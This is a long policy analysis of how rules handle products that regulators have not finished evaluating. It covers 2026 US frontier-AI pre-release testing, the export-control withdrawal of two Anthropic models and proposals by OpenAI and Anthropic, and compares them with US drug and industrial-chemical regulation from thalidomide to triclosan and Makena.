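Legislators can also postpone a whole set of rules. The AI Act has separate requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and most of them were due to apply from August 2026. Companies were expected to use technical standards to show compliance, but the European standards bodies had not finished writing them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the requirements until the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and the EU later postponed the rules.

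In August 2025, Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's AI law from February to June 30, 2026, because they could not agree on how to revise it. The law deals with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

These postponements differ from deferring a verdict on one model. Until a postponed duty begins, no company has to make a determination under it for any product, however clear the evidence. Once the duty is in force, a company that has not reached a verdict is still subject to a default rule, which may keep its model off the market. A postponement is also easier to see, because legislators must vote for it and the new date is public.

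The EU kept the start date for frontier model duties even though the guidance on how to meet them was late. The Code of Practice was due by May 2, 2025 and appeared on July 10, and the duties began on August 2. Companies had about three weeks to study the final text, though they had seen earlier drafts and the Commission could not fine them until a year after the duties began.

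## May a model be released if government testers have not finished?

No federal law in the United States makes a developer wait for government testers to finish before releasing a model. The government tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. In practice, though, the default looked more like prohibition in June 2026, when the government made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold one back. The government published no finding about any of them.

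### The federal testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI has said that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched, so its tests can make a model safer even when they don't end in a verdict.

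The public learns little about these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency on testing. In June, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Without such reports, outsiders can't distinguish an unfinished test from a finished one with a worrying result.

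### The 30-day window

On June 2, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which gave federal agencies until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". NIST has only a consulting role, although CAISI has done much of the government's testing so far.

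A participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model early to strengthen their defenses. The window may therefore close some time before the public release. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press.

The order contains no rule for a review that ends without a result. It calls only for a determination of whether a model is capable enough at hacking to be covered, not whether the model is safe. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is a strong form of default permission, because a developer can release its model on day 31 or decline to take part.

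Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company whose outside testers need ten weeks, gave the government its model for 30 days. If the government's testers also needed ten weeks, they would be less than halfway through when the 30 days ended, and the order would not require Halden to wait. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern that the review might be too short to identify the risks. It also noted that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it provides no new money for faster testing.

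### What the government has kept secret

The framework might fill the gap, but the administration has not published it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Most of what the public knows about the final version comes from unnamed people briefed on White House meetings about it. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run.

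During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they will release. That makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to fix whatever the testers find. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, so it isn't clear who would have to declare it finished. Axios did not report what happens if the review isn't finished by day 30.

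In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority for the program. It sued on September 1, as Allen (2026) explained on its behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

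On October 30, the White House's cyber office told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. But it supplied an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government cites another record, a draft of the executive order, for its legal authority. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before its release. The government's grounds for withholding the records include national security, confidential business information and legal privilege.

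The earliest of those 28 messages dates from June 25, when the government was already approving who could use unreleased models under a framework it would not complete for more than a month.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

The government can use export controls, the rules on which technologies Americans may supply to foreigners, to limit a developer's freedom to release a model. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used them to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

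On June 26, the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

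OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. On June 26, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. It added that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The delay lasted about 12 days, but OpenAI had no published date by which to expect an answer.

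The government said it was concerned that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Anthropic said that officials had given it "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning a trick that defeats a model's safeguards only for some kinds of request. It called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it could not share. But the order was not public when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, and no published test result supports the order.

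There was probably no agreed standard either. The classified process for measuring hacking ability was not due until August 1, seven weeks after the withdrawal. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the AI policy publication Transformer called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

Commerce dropped the controls and allowed the models to return after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Such commitments can be a sensible condition for selling a product, but they are not a finding that it is safe. The government made no public determination when it imposed the controls or when it lifted them, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious flaw or officials overreacted to a small one.

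### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare. Conner also asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Conner makes the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. In Conner's account, no single step amounts to licensing, but the administration now influences which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Participation may be voluntary, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. On this view, OpenAI agreed to the government's request because of the threat behind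 it.

People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described the order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The description fits June well, but it is harder to say how well it fits now. Both interventions came before the framework was finished, and outsiders don't know how the government has applied it since. The legal basis is also doubtful. Export controls are poorly suited to a model that people use over the internet, as a Harvard Law Review essay argues, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. A developer might have won in court, but the agency had other ways to hurt its business.

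An ordinary licensing system would also give developers a written standard, a decision with reasons and usually a right of appeal, none of which they got in June. Conner accepts that an administration may need the power to act against a dangerous model, and asks Congress to authorize temporary restrictions, subject to mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional override.

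### What the proposals would do with an unfinished test

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for federal testing in June, before the Commerce Department acted. The companies disagree about who should make the final decision.

OpenAI's blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory for the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish both CAISI's findings and its own response. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation, though the blueprint does not propose a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", developers could "deploy without penalty". US chemical law long had a similar rule, under which a manufacturer could generally go ahead once a 90-day review period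 had ended.

Anthropic published its framework eight days later. It proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with a government power to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail. The comparison comes from *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, as a close reading of OpenAI's blueprint. A power over models that fail does not by itself settle whether a developer may release a model that has neither passed nor failed. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the aviation agency has certified it, so a close copy of that system would prohibit release by default. If the government could only block a model after a failed test, an unfinished test would leave the developer free to release it.

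In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June as a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. It would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Congressional Research Service describes the draft as containing transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models. That description leaves open whether a developer would have to wait for the results before releasing a model. Khan calculates that the draft implies funding of roughly $100 million a year for CAISI.

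The act was still a discussion draft on July 9. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation later wrote that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation within weeks. However, the June order remains the main federal policy on testing before release.

### The argument over the deadline

Khan's main objection to OpenAI's plan is that developers could release a model if CAISI missed its testing deadline. The more models CAISI receives, the more deadlines it will miss, and the more models will reach the public untested. Khan thinks this "inverts the usual precautionary logic", since the regulator's overload becomes a reason to allow a release.

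Under OpenAI's plan, a developer would also have to publish CAISI's findings and could still be liable for severe harm. Khan considers these safeguards workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo them. A missed deadline also weakens the publication requirement, because there may be no finished findings to publish.

More money might not solve the problem quickly. Running tests takes far less computing power than training a model, so Khan expects testing to be limited by shortages of experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and of computers cleared for classified work. If Congress can't fund CAISI to match its workload, Khan suggests changing what happens at the deadline, such as granting a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

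The opposing worry is that a tester without a deadline could block a model indefinitely without having to show that it is dangerous. A slow review harms the developer far more than the government. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration could exploit such delays to extract concessions, including on what a model is allowed to say. Conner's article gives a similar example, in which a president holds up one company's model while approving a competitor's. Some critics worry about ordinary delay as much as abuse. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, has said that reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks".

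This worry is hard to dismiss after June, when OpenAI waited 12 days for permission that no law required. A deadline would have protected the company against a much longer wait, and Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. But a deadline can limit the government's power to delay without automatically allowing release the first time a test runs late.

### Seven models and four tests

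How much the choice of default matters depends on whether the overload is temporary. Suppose a tester can finish four evaluations a quarter and receives seven models on the first day. Seven is plausible, since Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and each would have to submit fewer than two models on average. The tester takes the oldest submissions first and has until the end of the quarter to evaluate each one.

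Automatic permission lets three of the seven models go on sale untested at the end of the quarter, while automatic prohibition keeps them off the market until the tester reaches them. The third rule gives the tester a single one-quarter extension, after which a developer may release its model whether or not the test is finished.

If seven more models arrive every quarter, the results after a year are as follows:

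| Rule | Models tested | Released untested | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic permission | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Automatic prohibition | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| One fixed extension | 16 | 5 | 7 |

The tester completes 16 evaluations under every rule, because changing the default doesn't add staff. The default only determines whether the shortage affects the public or developers. Under automatic permission, the public uses 12 models that the government has not finished testing. Automatic prohibition instead makes developers wait, and their wait keeps growing. A model submitted at the start of the second year would have 12 others ahead of it and would not get a result until the last quarter of that year, when its developer might already have a better model.

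Most of the extension's benefit comes in the first six months, when no model is released untested. In the third quarter, the extensions for two models run out before the tester reaches them, and in the fourth quarter, the extensions for three do. From then on, three models a quarter are released untested, as under automatic permission, but their developers have waited twice as long. If the extension ended in prohibition instead, those models would stay off the market, and developers would again be waiting for more testers.

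The extension works much better if the first quarter was unusual. If only four models arrive in each later quarter, the tester finishes the three leftovers and one new model in the second quarter, and the other three new models get the extension. This can continue indefinitely without any model going on sale untested, and no developer waits more than two quarters. Automatic permission would have let three models go on sale untested in the first quarter.

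So Khan's suggestion would work well for a surge but poorly for a permanent shortage, which needs more testers, funded by taxpayers or developer fees, or fewer full tests. OpenAI's blueprint would help reduce the number of full tests, because it calls for clear thresholds for when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. The tester could also screen all seven models briefly and start with the most dangerous instead of the first to arrive. The order matters a great deal under automatic permission, because it determines which models escape testing. If models were tested in order of arrival, a developer with a doubtful model would have a reason to submit it in a busy quarter.

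An extension would also burden developers less if they could supply vetted customers in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 from late June. But extra time is useful only if the tester has a way to test for the danger. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, two of the dangers that OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate. For those, the law would need to specify what the developer may do if the extension ends without a result.

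## What happened to drugs that regulators had not finished judging?

OpenAI's proposal that a developer could release its model once CAISI missed a deadline resembles the rule the United States used for new drugs from 1938 to 1962. A company could start selling a drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days of the application. Congress dropped the rule after the sedative thalidomide nearly reached the US market, and a new drug now needs FDA approval first. But many other drugs stayed on sale for years, and some for decades, while the FDA was still evaluating them.

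### Thalidomide and the 60-day rule

In 1937, a liquid medicine killed 107 people in the United States. Its manufacturer had not tested it for toxicity and had broken the law only by calling it an "elixir", a word reserved for products containing alcohol, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. However, FDA could still stop a sale only if it acted in time.

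Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960 and received the thalidomide application about a month later. Her supervisors gave it to her because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review. Europeans had been taking thalidomide for about three years, and Germans could buy it without a prescription, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

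In an oral history for FDA, Kelsey recalled that the agency had only 12 or 13 medical officers to review new drugs, several of them half-time. On the fifty-ninth day, a reminder would go out to send the company a letter if anyone had concerns. She understood that FDA had once let the 60 days run out by mistake.

Kelsey had no evidence that thalidomide was dangerous, but the evidence for its safety was weak. The application contained about 30 doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to studies. A pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed the drug very poorly, which might explain why it seemed so harmless to them. The chemist, who could read German, found mistakes in the company's translations.

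On November 10, 1960, Kelsey wrote to the manufacturer, Richardson-Merrell, that its application was incomplete. This restarted the 60 days, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains. The company sent more material, Kelsey asked for more evidence, and the 60 days restarted several times. Early in 1961, she read in a medical journal that some long-term users had developed painful and possibly permanent nerve damage, which gave her another reason to question the drug. Late that year, doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

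When the company withdrew its application, FDA had still not determined whether thalidomide was safe. It had deferred the question for about 18 months, which prevented a great deal of harm by keeping the drug off the general market. The drug would have been permitted by default if Kelsey had not objected, and each of her letters kept it prohibited for another 60 days. But none of her early objections concerned birth defects, so a more careful application might well have succeeded before anyone knew the drug caused them.

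The delay did not protect everyone. The 1938 law let companies distribute unapproved drugs for testing with little oversight, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*. Richardson-Merrell had sent thalidomide samples to American doctors, and officials could not recover all of them. Hektoen International (2017) reports that by the time the company withdrew its application, at least 17 babies in the United States had birth defects related to the drug.

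### What Congress changed in 1962

In the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the U.S. Congress prohibited the sale of any new drug without an approval in effect. FDA now had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless both sides agreed to more time. If FDA missed this deadline, the company could no longer start selling the drug.

Congress also required FDA to refuse a drug if the agency has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe", or if the company has not done adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods. Halden, the hypothetical company whose model broke into three of ten well-defended systems, has only a half-finished outside test and no agreed number of break-ins that counts as too many. Under a similar AI law, a regulator would have to refuse the model for lack of information, even though it could not show that the model was dangerous.

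This strict default can keep a useful drug from patients who need it, but it gives the company a reason to supply good evidence quickly. The law was less strict about drugs that FDA had already approved. To withdraw one, the agency normally had to give notice and offer a hearing. Only the head of the health department could suspend an approval immediately, and the drug had to pose an imminent danger to public health.

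US drug regulation still grants permission by default at an earlier stage, the start of clinical trials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company may start a trial 30 days after FDA receives its application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". The rule was still in force in January 2025. In *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, FDA acknowledges that reviewers have little time and explains that this is why it needs to be able to stop a trial quickly.

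A missed danger is easier to contain in a trial than on the market. A trial exposes a limited number of people, named investigators supervise them, and the company has to keep records that would reveal a problem. The 1962 law also made participants' consent a normal condition of testing, though investigators could skip it when they thought it was not feasible or not in the patient's interest. These limits make the default defensible. Richardson-Merrell distributed samples without these limits and called it testing, much as Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" while anyone could use it.

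### The drugs already on sale

The 1962 law also required evidence that a drug worked, but FDA had been letting drugs onto the market since 1938 after considering only their safety. Manufacturers with applications in effect got two years before they had to prove effectiveness, as an appeals court explained in *Bentex Pharmaceuticals Inc v. Richardson* (OpenJurist). Some products that had never needed an application were permanently exempt, as long as their labels stayed the same.

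FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to make a first assessment of more than 3,400 drugs, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. The agency then reviewed the results and published its own findings. It also applied each finding to identical, related or similar products, so it didn't have to judge each one separately. These included an even larger number of products that companies had started selling without approval.

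The American Public Health Association sued over the slow pace of the review, and in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), a federal court put FDA on a timetable. By 1984, FDA had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective (about 32% of those judged), but 167 were still pending. These figures come from Knowledge (XXG)'s *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, and are best treated as approximate.

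When FDA ruled against a drug, it formally found that the drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness for at least one use on its label. This didn't prove the drug was useless. But for up to two decades after Congress began asking for proof, many patients paid for treatments that nobody had shown to work, perhaps instead of better ones.

The last cases have taken far longer. On May 27, 2026, FDA published a final decision on a group of hormone combinations, in a case whose original docket number dates from 1976. FDA's list still has five open entries. Two are for forms of Donnatal, which combines a barbiturate with drugs that relax the gut. Another covers amphetamines, although an open case may concern only one of a drug's uses. Under FDA policy, these drugs may stay on the market until the agency decides.

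FDA had good reason to leave the drugs on sale at first. It had already reviewed their safety, and removing them all in 1962 would have taken about two effective drugs from patients for every ineffective one. That argument weakened as test results came in. But a manufacturer whose drug had done badly could keep selling it until proceedings ended, so it could be worth requesting a hearing the company expected to lose.

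### Triclosan and the unfinished rule

In 1972, FDA began reviewing drugs sold without a prescription. It planned to write a rule, called a monograph, for each type of drug rather than judge every product. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2013), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit compared a monograph to a recipe. The monograph lists the active ingredients that FDA considers safe and effective, and a manufacturer that follows it does not need separate approval. By December 2010, FDA had published 125 final rules this way.

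The review had a category for ingredients with too little evidence to judge. While a rule was still a draft, FDA let companies keep selling products with these ingredients unless it had determined that the products were a potential health hazard. Once the rule was final, FDA treated the ingredients like those it had found unsafe or ineffective, and companies could not use them without individual approval. A product could therefore stay on sale without enough evidence for as long as the rule remained unfinished.

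Antibacterial soap containing triclosan stayed on sale for decades because FDA left two draft rules unfinished. The drafts, published in 1978 and 1994, would both have excluded triclosan because the agency had not determined that the ingredient was safe and effective for any use. FDA eventually told the public that it had no evidence that soap with triclosan worked better than ordinary soap and water.

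FDA blamed the delay partly on new science. Animal studies had suggested that triclosan interferes with hormones, and laboratory work had suggested that antiseptics might help bacteria resist antibiotics. These were serious questions, and a rule that ignored them would have been out of date. But under FDA's policy, these new reasons to doubt triclosan also kept it on the market longer.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued in July 2010 to make FDA finish its review. The trial court decided NRDC had no right to sue, but the appeals court disagreed in March 2013. One NRDC member, a veterinary technician, washed her hands more than 50 times a day with triclosan soap her employer supplied. The appeals court held that her exposure to a potentially dangerous product was enough for NRDC to sue, even though scientists were not sure triclosan harmed people.

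FDA then agreed to a court-supervised timetable. *FDA Enters Into Consent Decree* (Karst, 2013) lists a deadline for each stage of three rules, the first of which was due by September 15, 2016. The agency also had to report its progress to the court and NRDC every six months.

FDA met the first final deadline nine days early. In *Safety and Effectiveness of Consumer Antiseptics* (2016), it rejected triclosan and 18 other ingredients for consumer soaps and body washes, and gave companies a year to comply. FDA concluded that manufacturers had not supplied enough evidence that the ingredients were safe for long-term daily use or better than plain soap. It did not find that triclosan had harmed people. NRDC complained in *What the Triclosan Victory Means and Doesn't Mean* that the decision had taken "40 long years". FDA had published its first proposal for these products in 1974.

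Even in the 2016 rule, FDA deferred its decision on three ingredients, including benzalkonium chloride, after their manufacturers asked for time to finish new studies. It set no final date in the rule and said only that it would decide after the studies, or "at a later date" if companies did not complete them.

FDA again deferred three ingredients in April 2019, when it ruled on leave-on antiseptics such as hand sanitizer. It rejected 28 others, but only a small percentage of the products on sale contained any of them, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Another Final Rule on Antiseptics* (2019). The undecided ingredients must therefore have accounted for most of the market. FDA had met its deadline for triclosan, but counting the decided ingredients would have made the rule look much more complete than it was.

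In March 2020, Congress replaced the monograph rules with administrative orders as part of a pandemic relief law, the CARES Act. FDA can usually issue an order faster than a regulation. This helps when the delay comes from drafting and clearing a rule, but not when it comes from a missing study.

### Makena and the trial that came late

In 1992, FDA created accelerated approval, largely in response to the AIDS epidemic. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumor shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must also run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients live longer or feel better. The approval has no expiry date, so the drug normally stays on sale until the company or FDA withdraws it.

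*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review for a nonprofit that evaluates medical treatments, credits the pathway with early access to HIV drugs and several important cancer treatments. It cites an estimate that patients with cancer had gained 263,000 years of life from the pathway by 2022. About half of the drugs given accelerated approval between 1992 and 2021 went on to full approval, typically after about three years.

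Makena shows what can happen when a confirmatory trial is late. FDA approved the drug in 2011 to prevent premature births, after a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early, according to RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*. Fewer premature births would probably mean healthier babies, but the company still had to prove this. It finished the confirmatory trial in 2019, 64 months late, BioPharma Dive reported. That trial was nearly four times the size of the first. FDA said it did not show that Makena improved the babies' health or even reduced premature births.

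FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and resisted withdrawal so that it could keep selling the drug while it did more studies, according to Fortune (2023). FDA announced its final decision in April 2023, and selling Makena became illegal that day. The drug had been on the market for 12 years.

The late trial caused more than twice as much delay as the 30 months between the proposal and the withdrawal, though most criticism of the case has focused on those months. If the company had finished the trial on schedule, doctors would have known around 2014 that the drug probably did not work.

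*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report from the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Most of the 104 had no late trials, so default permission did not always lead to delay. But 35 had at least one trial that had missed its original completion date, and four had trials that were between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion over four years on the drugs with late trials, even though those trials had not yet confirmed that the drugs worked.

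### A trial already under way

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the drug is approved, and companies must report on trial progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. Congress also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

The first change addresses the delay that mattered most for Makena. Recruiting patients for a trial is harder once they can get the drug from their own doctors, so a company that starts its trial before approval is more likely to finish it. FDA's draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), explains how the agency would use the new power. A company must have started enrolling patients and set a realistic completion date, among other things. FDA had already refused a Regeneron cancer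 drug in March 2024 over enrollment in its confirmatory trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*.

FDA has made exceptions. In September 2025, it approved Forzinity for a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, although the company did not have to start enrolling until early 2026. The exception may have been sensible with so few patients, but it also brought back the risk that Congress had tried to remove.

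Withdrawals may also have become faster. FDA removed Pepaxto, a cancer drug, seven months after first proposing to do so, compared with 30 months for Makena. But Pepaxto is only one case, and Avastin's manufacturer lost its dispute over a breast cancer approval in 11 months under the old rules. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that FDA was already withdrawing more cancer approvals before the law changed.

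Late trials are still common. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano found 24 overdue requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, and the longest delay was 59 months. They counted requirements, while the inspector general counted drug applications, so the fall from 35 to 24 does not show how much the problem has improved.

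Regulators don't always reach a final decision after a trial finishes, either. Ocaliva, a liver drug, received accelerated approval in 2016. Its confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit, but a comparison with untreated patients outside the trial suggested one. FDA decided the evidence was not good enough for full approval but let the company keep selling the drug under the accelerated approval while the agency considered more data. In 2025, FDA found further safety problems and asked the company to withdraw the drug, and it did.

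### Where the comparison with AI works

Accelerated approval resembles releasing a frontier model on the basis of stand-in tests. In both cases, someone has to decide how high a result must be to predict the outcome that matters. OpenAI found this difficult for GPT-6 Astra's biology tests. FDA faced a similar problem in 2016 with Exondys 51, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack a protein called dystrophin. Key staff thought that dystrophin levels of at least 10% of normal would reasonably predict a benefit. The drug produced less than 1%, and FDA approved it anyway. The company missed its deadline for confirming the benefit and still sells the drug.

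But a drug company can usually define the outcome that would settle the question. For Makena, researchers could count premature births and check the health of the babies. AI developers have no agreed equivalent for the most serious risks, because nobody can run a trial and wait to see whether a model contributes to a catastrophe. Even a laboratory trial with beginners is only a stand-in for that outcome. An AI law that copied accelerated approval would have to specify what the later study should measure, or nobody could tell when a company had completed it.

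AI models also change much faster than drugs. Makena was the same substance in 2023 as in 2011, so a trial more than five years late still produced useful evidence. An equally late study of an AI model would describe a product that hardly anyone used. An unjudged model may leave the market within a year or two, which is some comfort. But if its successor arrives with new abilities and its own unfinished review, the public is always using a model that nobody has judged.

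FDA partly avoided this problem in its review of older drugs by applying one finding to all similar products. An AI regulator could do the same for minor versions of a model, but it could not safely extend a favorable finding to a much more capable successor because it would need to test the new abilities. An unfavorable finding might carry over more easily, at least until the developer showed it had fixed the problem.

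Drugs and AI models differ most in who bears the risk. A patient with a fatal disease may reasonably accept an unproven drug, because the same person stands to gain or lose. That is the main justification for accelerated approval, and it is much weaker for a model that could help a customer attack someone else. Drugs can also harm people who did not choose to take them, though. Thalidomide injured children whose mothers had taken it, and antibacterial soap may contribute to resistant infections in people who never use it.

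Harm to outsiders also made the delay harder to challenge in court. NRDC had sued over a second soap ingredient, triclocarban, but had no evidence that its members used it, so it argued that the chemical could help create resistant bacteria that would threaten everyone. The appeals court rejected that part of the case because the harm was not particular enough to NRDC's members. Someone who worried that a stranger would misuse an unjudged AI model might have the same difficulty.

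## What happened to industrial chemicals when the review period ran out?

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a limited period to review each new chemical, such as a solvent or plastic. If the EPA did not object in time, the company could start making it. New drugs, by contrast, have needed approval before sale in the United States since 1962. Congress reversed the rule for new chemicals in 2016, so companies must now wait for the EPA's decision, and the agency has worked under both rules. OpenAI has proposed a rule similar to the earlier one for AI models when government testers miss their deadline.

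### Ninety days to object

The act covers most industrial chemicals but not pesticides, drugs, food additives or cosmetics, which have their own laws. An older edition of the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices* contains the original procedure for a new chemical:

1. The company notified EPA at least 90 days before starting production. It described the chemical, the planned quantity and the intended uses, and handed over any safety data it already had.
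2. EPA could extend the 90 days for good cause, by up to another 90 days in total, and had to publish its reasons.
3. To restrict a chemical because it knew too little about it, EPA had to make two findings. One was that it lacked the information for a reasoned evaluation. The other was either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that the company would make a lot of it and substantial amounts would reach people or the environment.
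4. EPA could then propose an order, but only up to 45 days before the period ended. If the company objected, the order did not take effect, and EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction unless the objections changed its mind.
5. If EPA did nothing, the company could start production when the period ended. For an ordinary new chemical, EPA did not even have to explain why it had not acted.

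The regulator had less than the full 90 days to propose an order. If a similar law applied to Halden, the hypothetical AI company, and Halden gave notice on January 11, 2027, the day it finished training its model, the review period would end on April 11. The regulator could propose an order only until February 25, but Halden's outside testers would not finish until March 29. Unless the regulator extended the period, it would have to propose an order on incomplete evidence, go to court, or let the model go on sale.

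Companies did not have to test a new chemical before notifying EPA, and they generally chose not to, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office. EPA therefore estimated a chemical's toxicity by comparing it with tested chemicals of similar structure. The agency believed this method produced more false alarms than missed dangers, but had done only limited studies to check. The method was particularly weak at predicting general health effects, and it depended on finding a suitable chemical for comparison.

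Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told a Senate committee that EPA formally assessed the risks of only about 20% of the new chemicals it received between 1976 and 2016 (Freedhoff, 2026, *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff*). The rest went into commerce without a formal assessment. Sometimes EPA had taken a quick look and felt confident that the chemical was safe, but at other times it did not know enough to be sure, and the 90-day review period ran out before it could act.

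Freedhoff did not say how many chemicals belonged to each group. The numbers matter because a quick look by an experienced chemist involves at least an informal judgment, which an expired deadline does not. She also helped negotiate the 2016 reform as a congressional staffer, so she has some reason to stress the old system's faults. But GAO had described much the same weaknesses 11 years before the reform.

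### Evidence before tests

About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979, and the act let companies keep selling them without review. EPA could order tests only if it first found that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and it reached people or the environment on a substantial scale. EPA also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.

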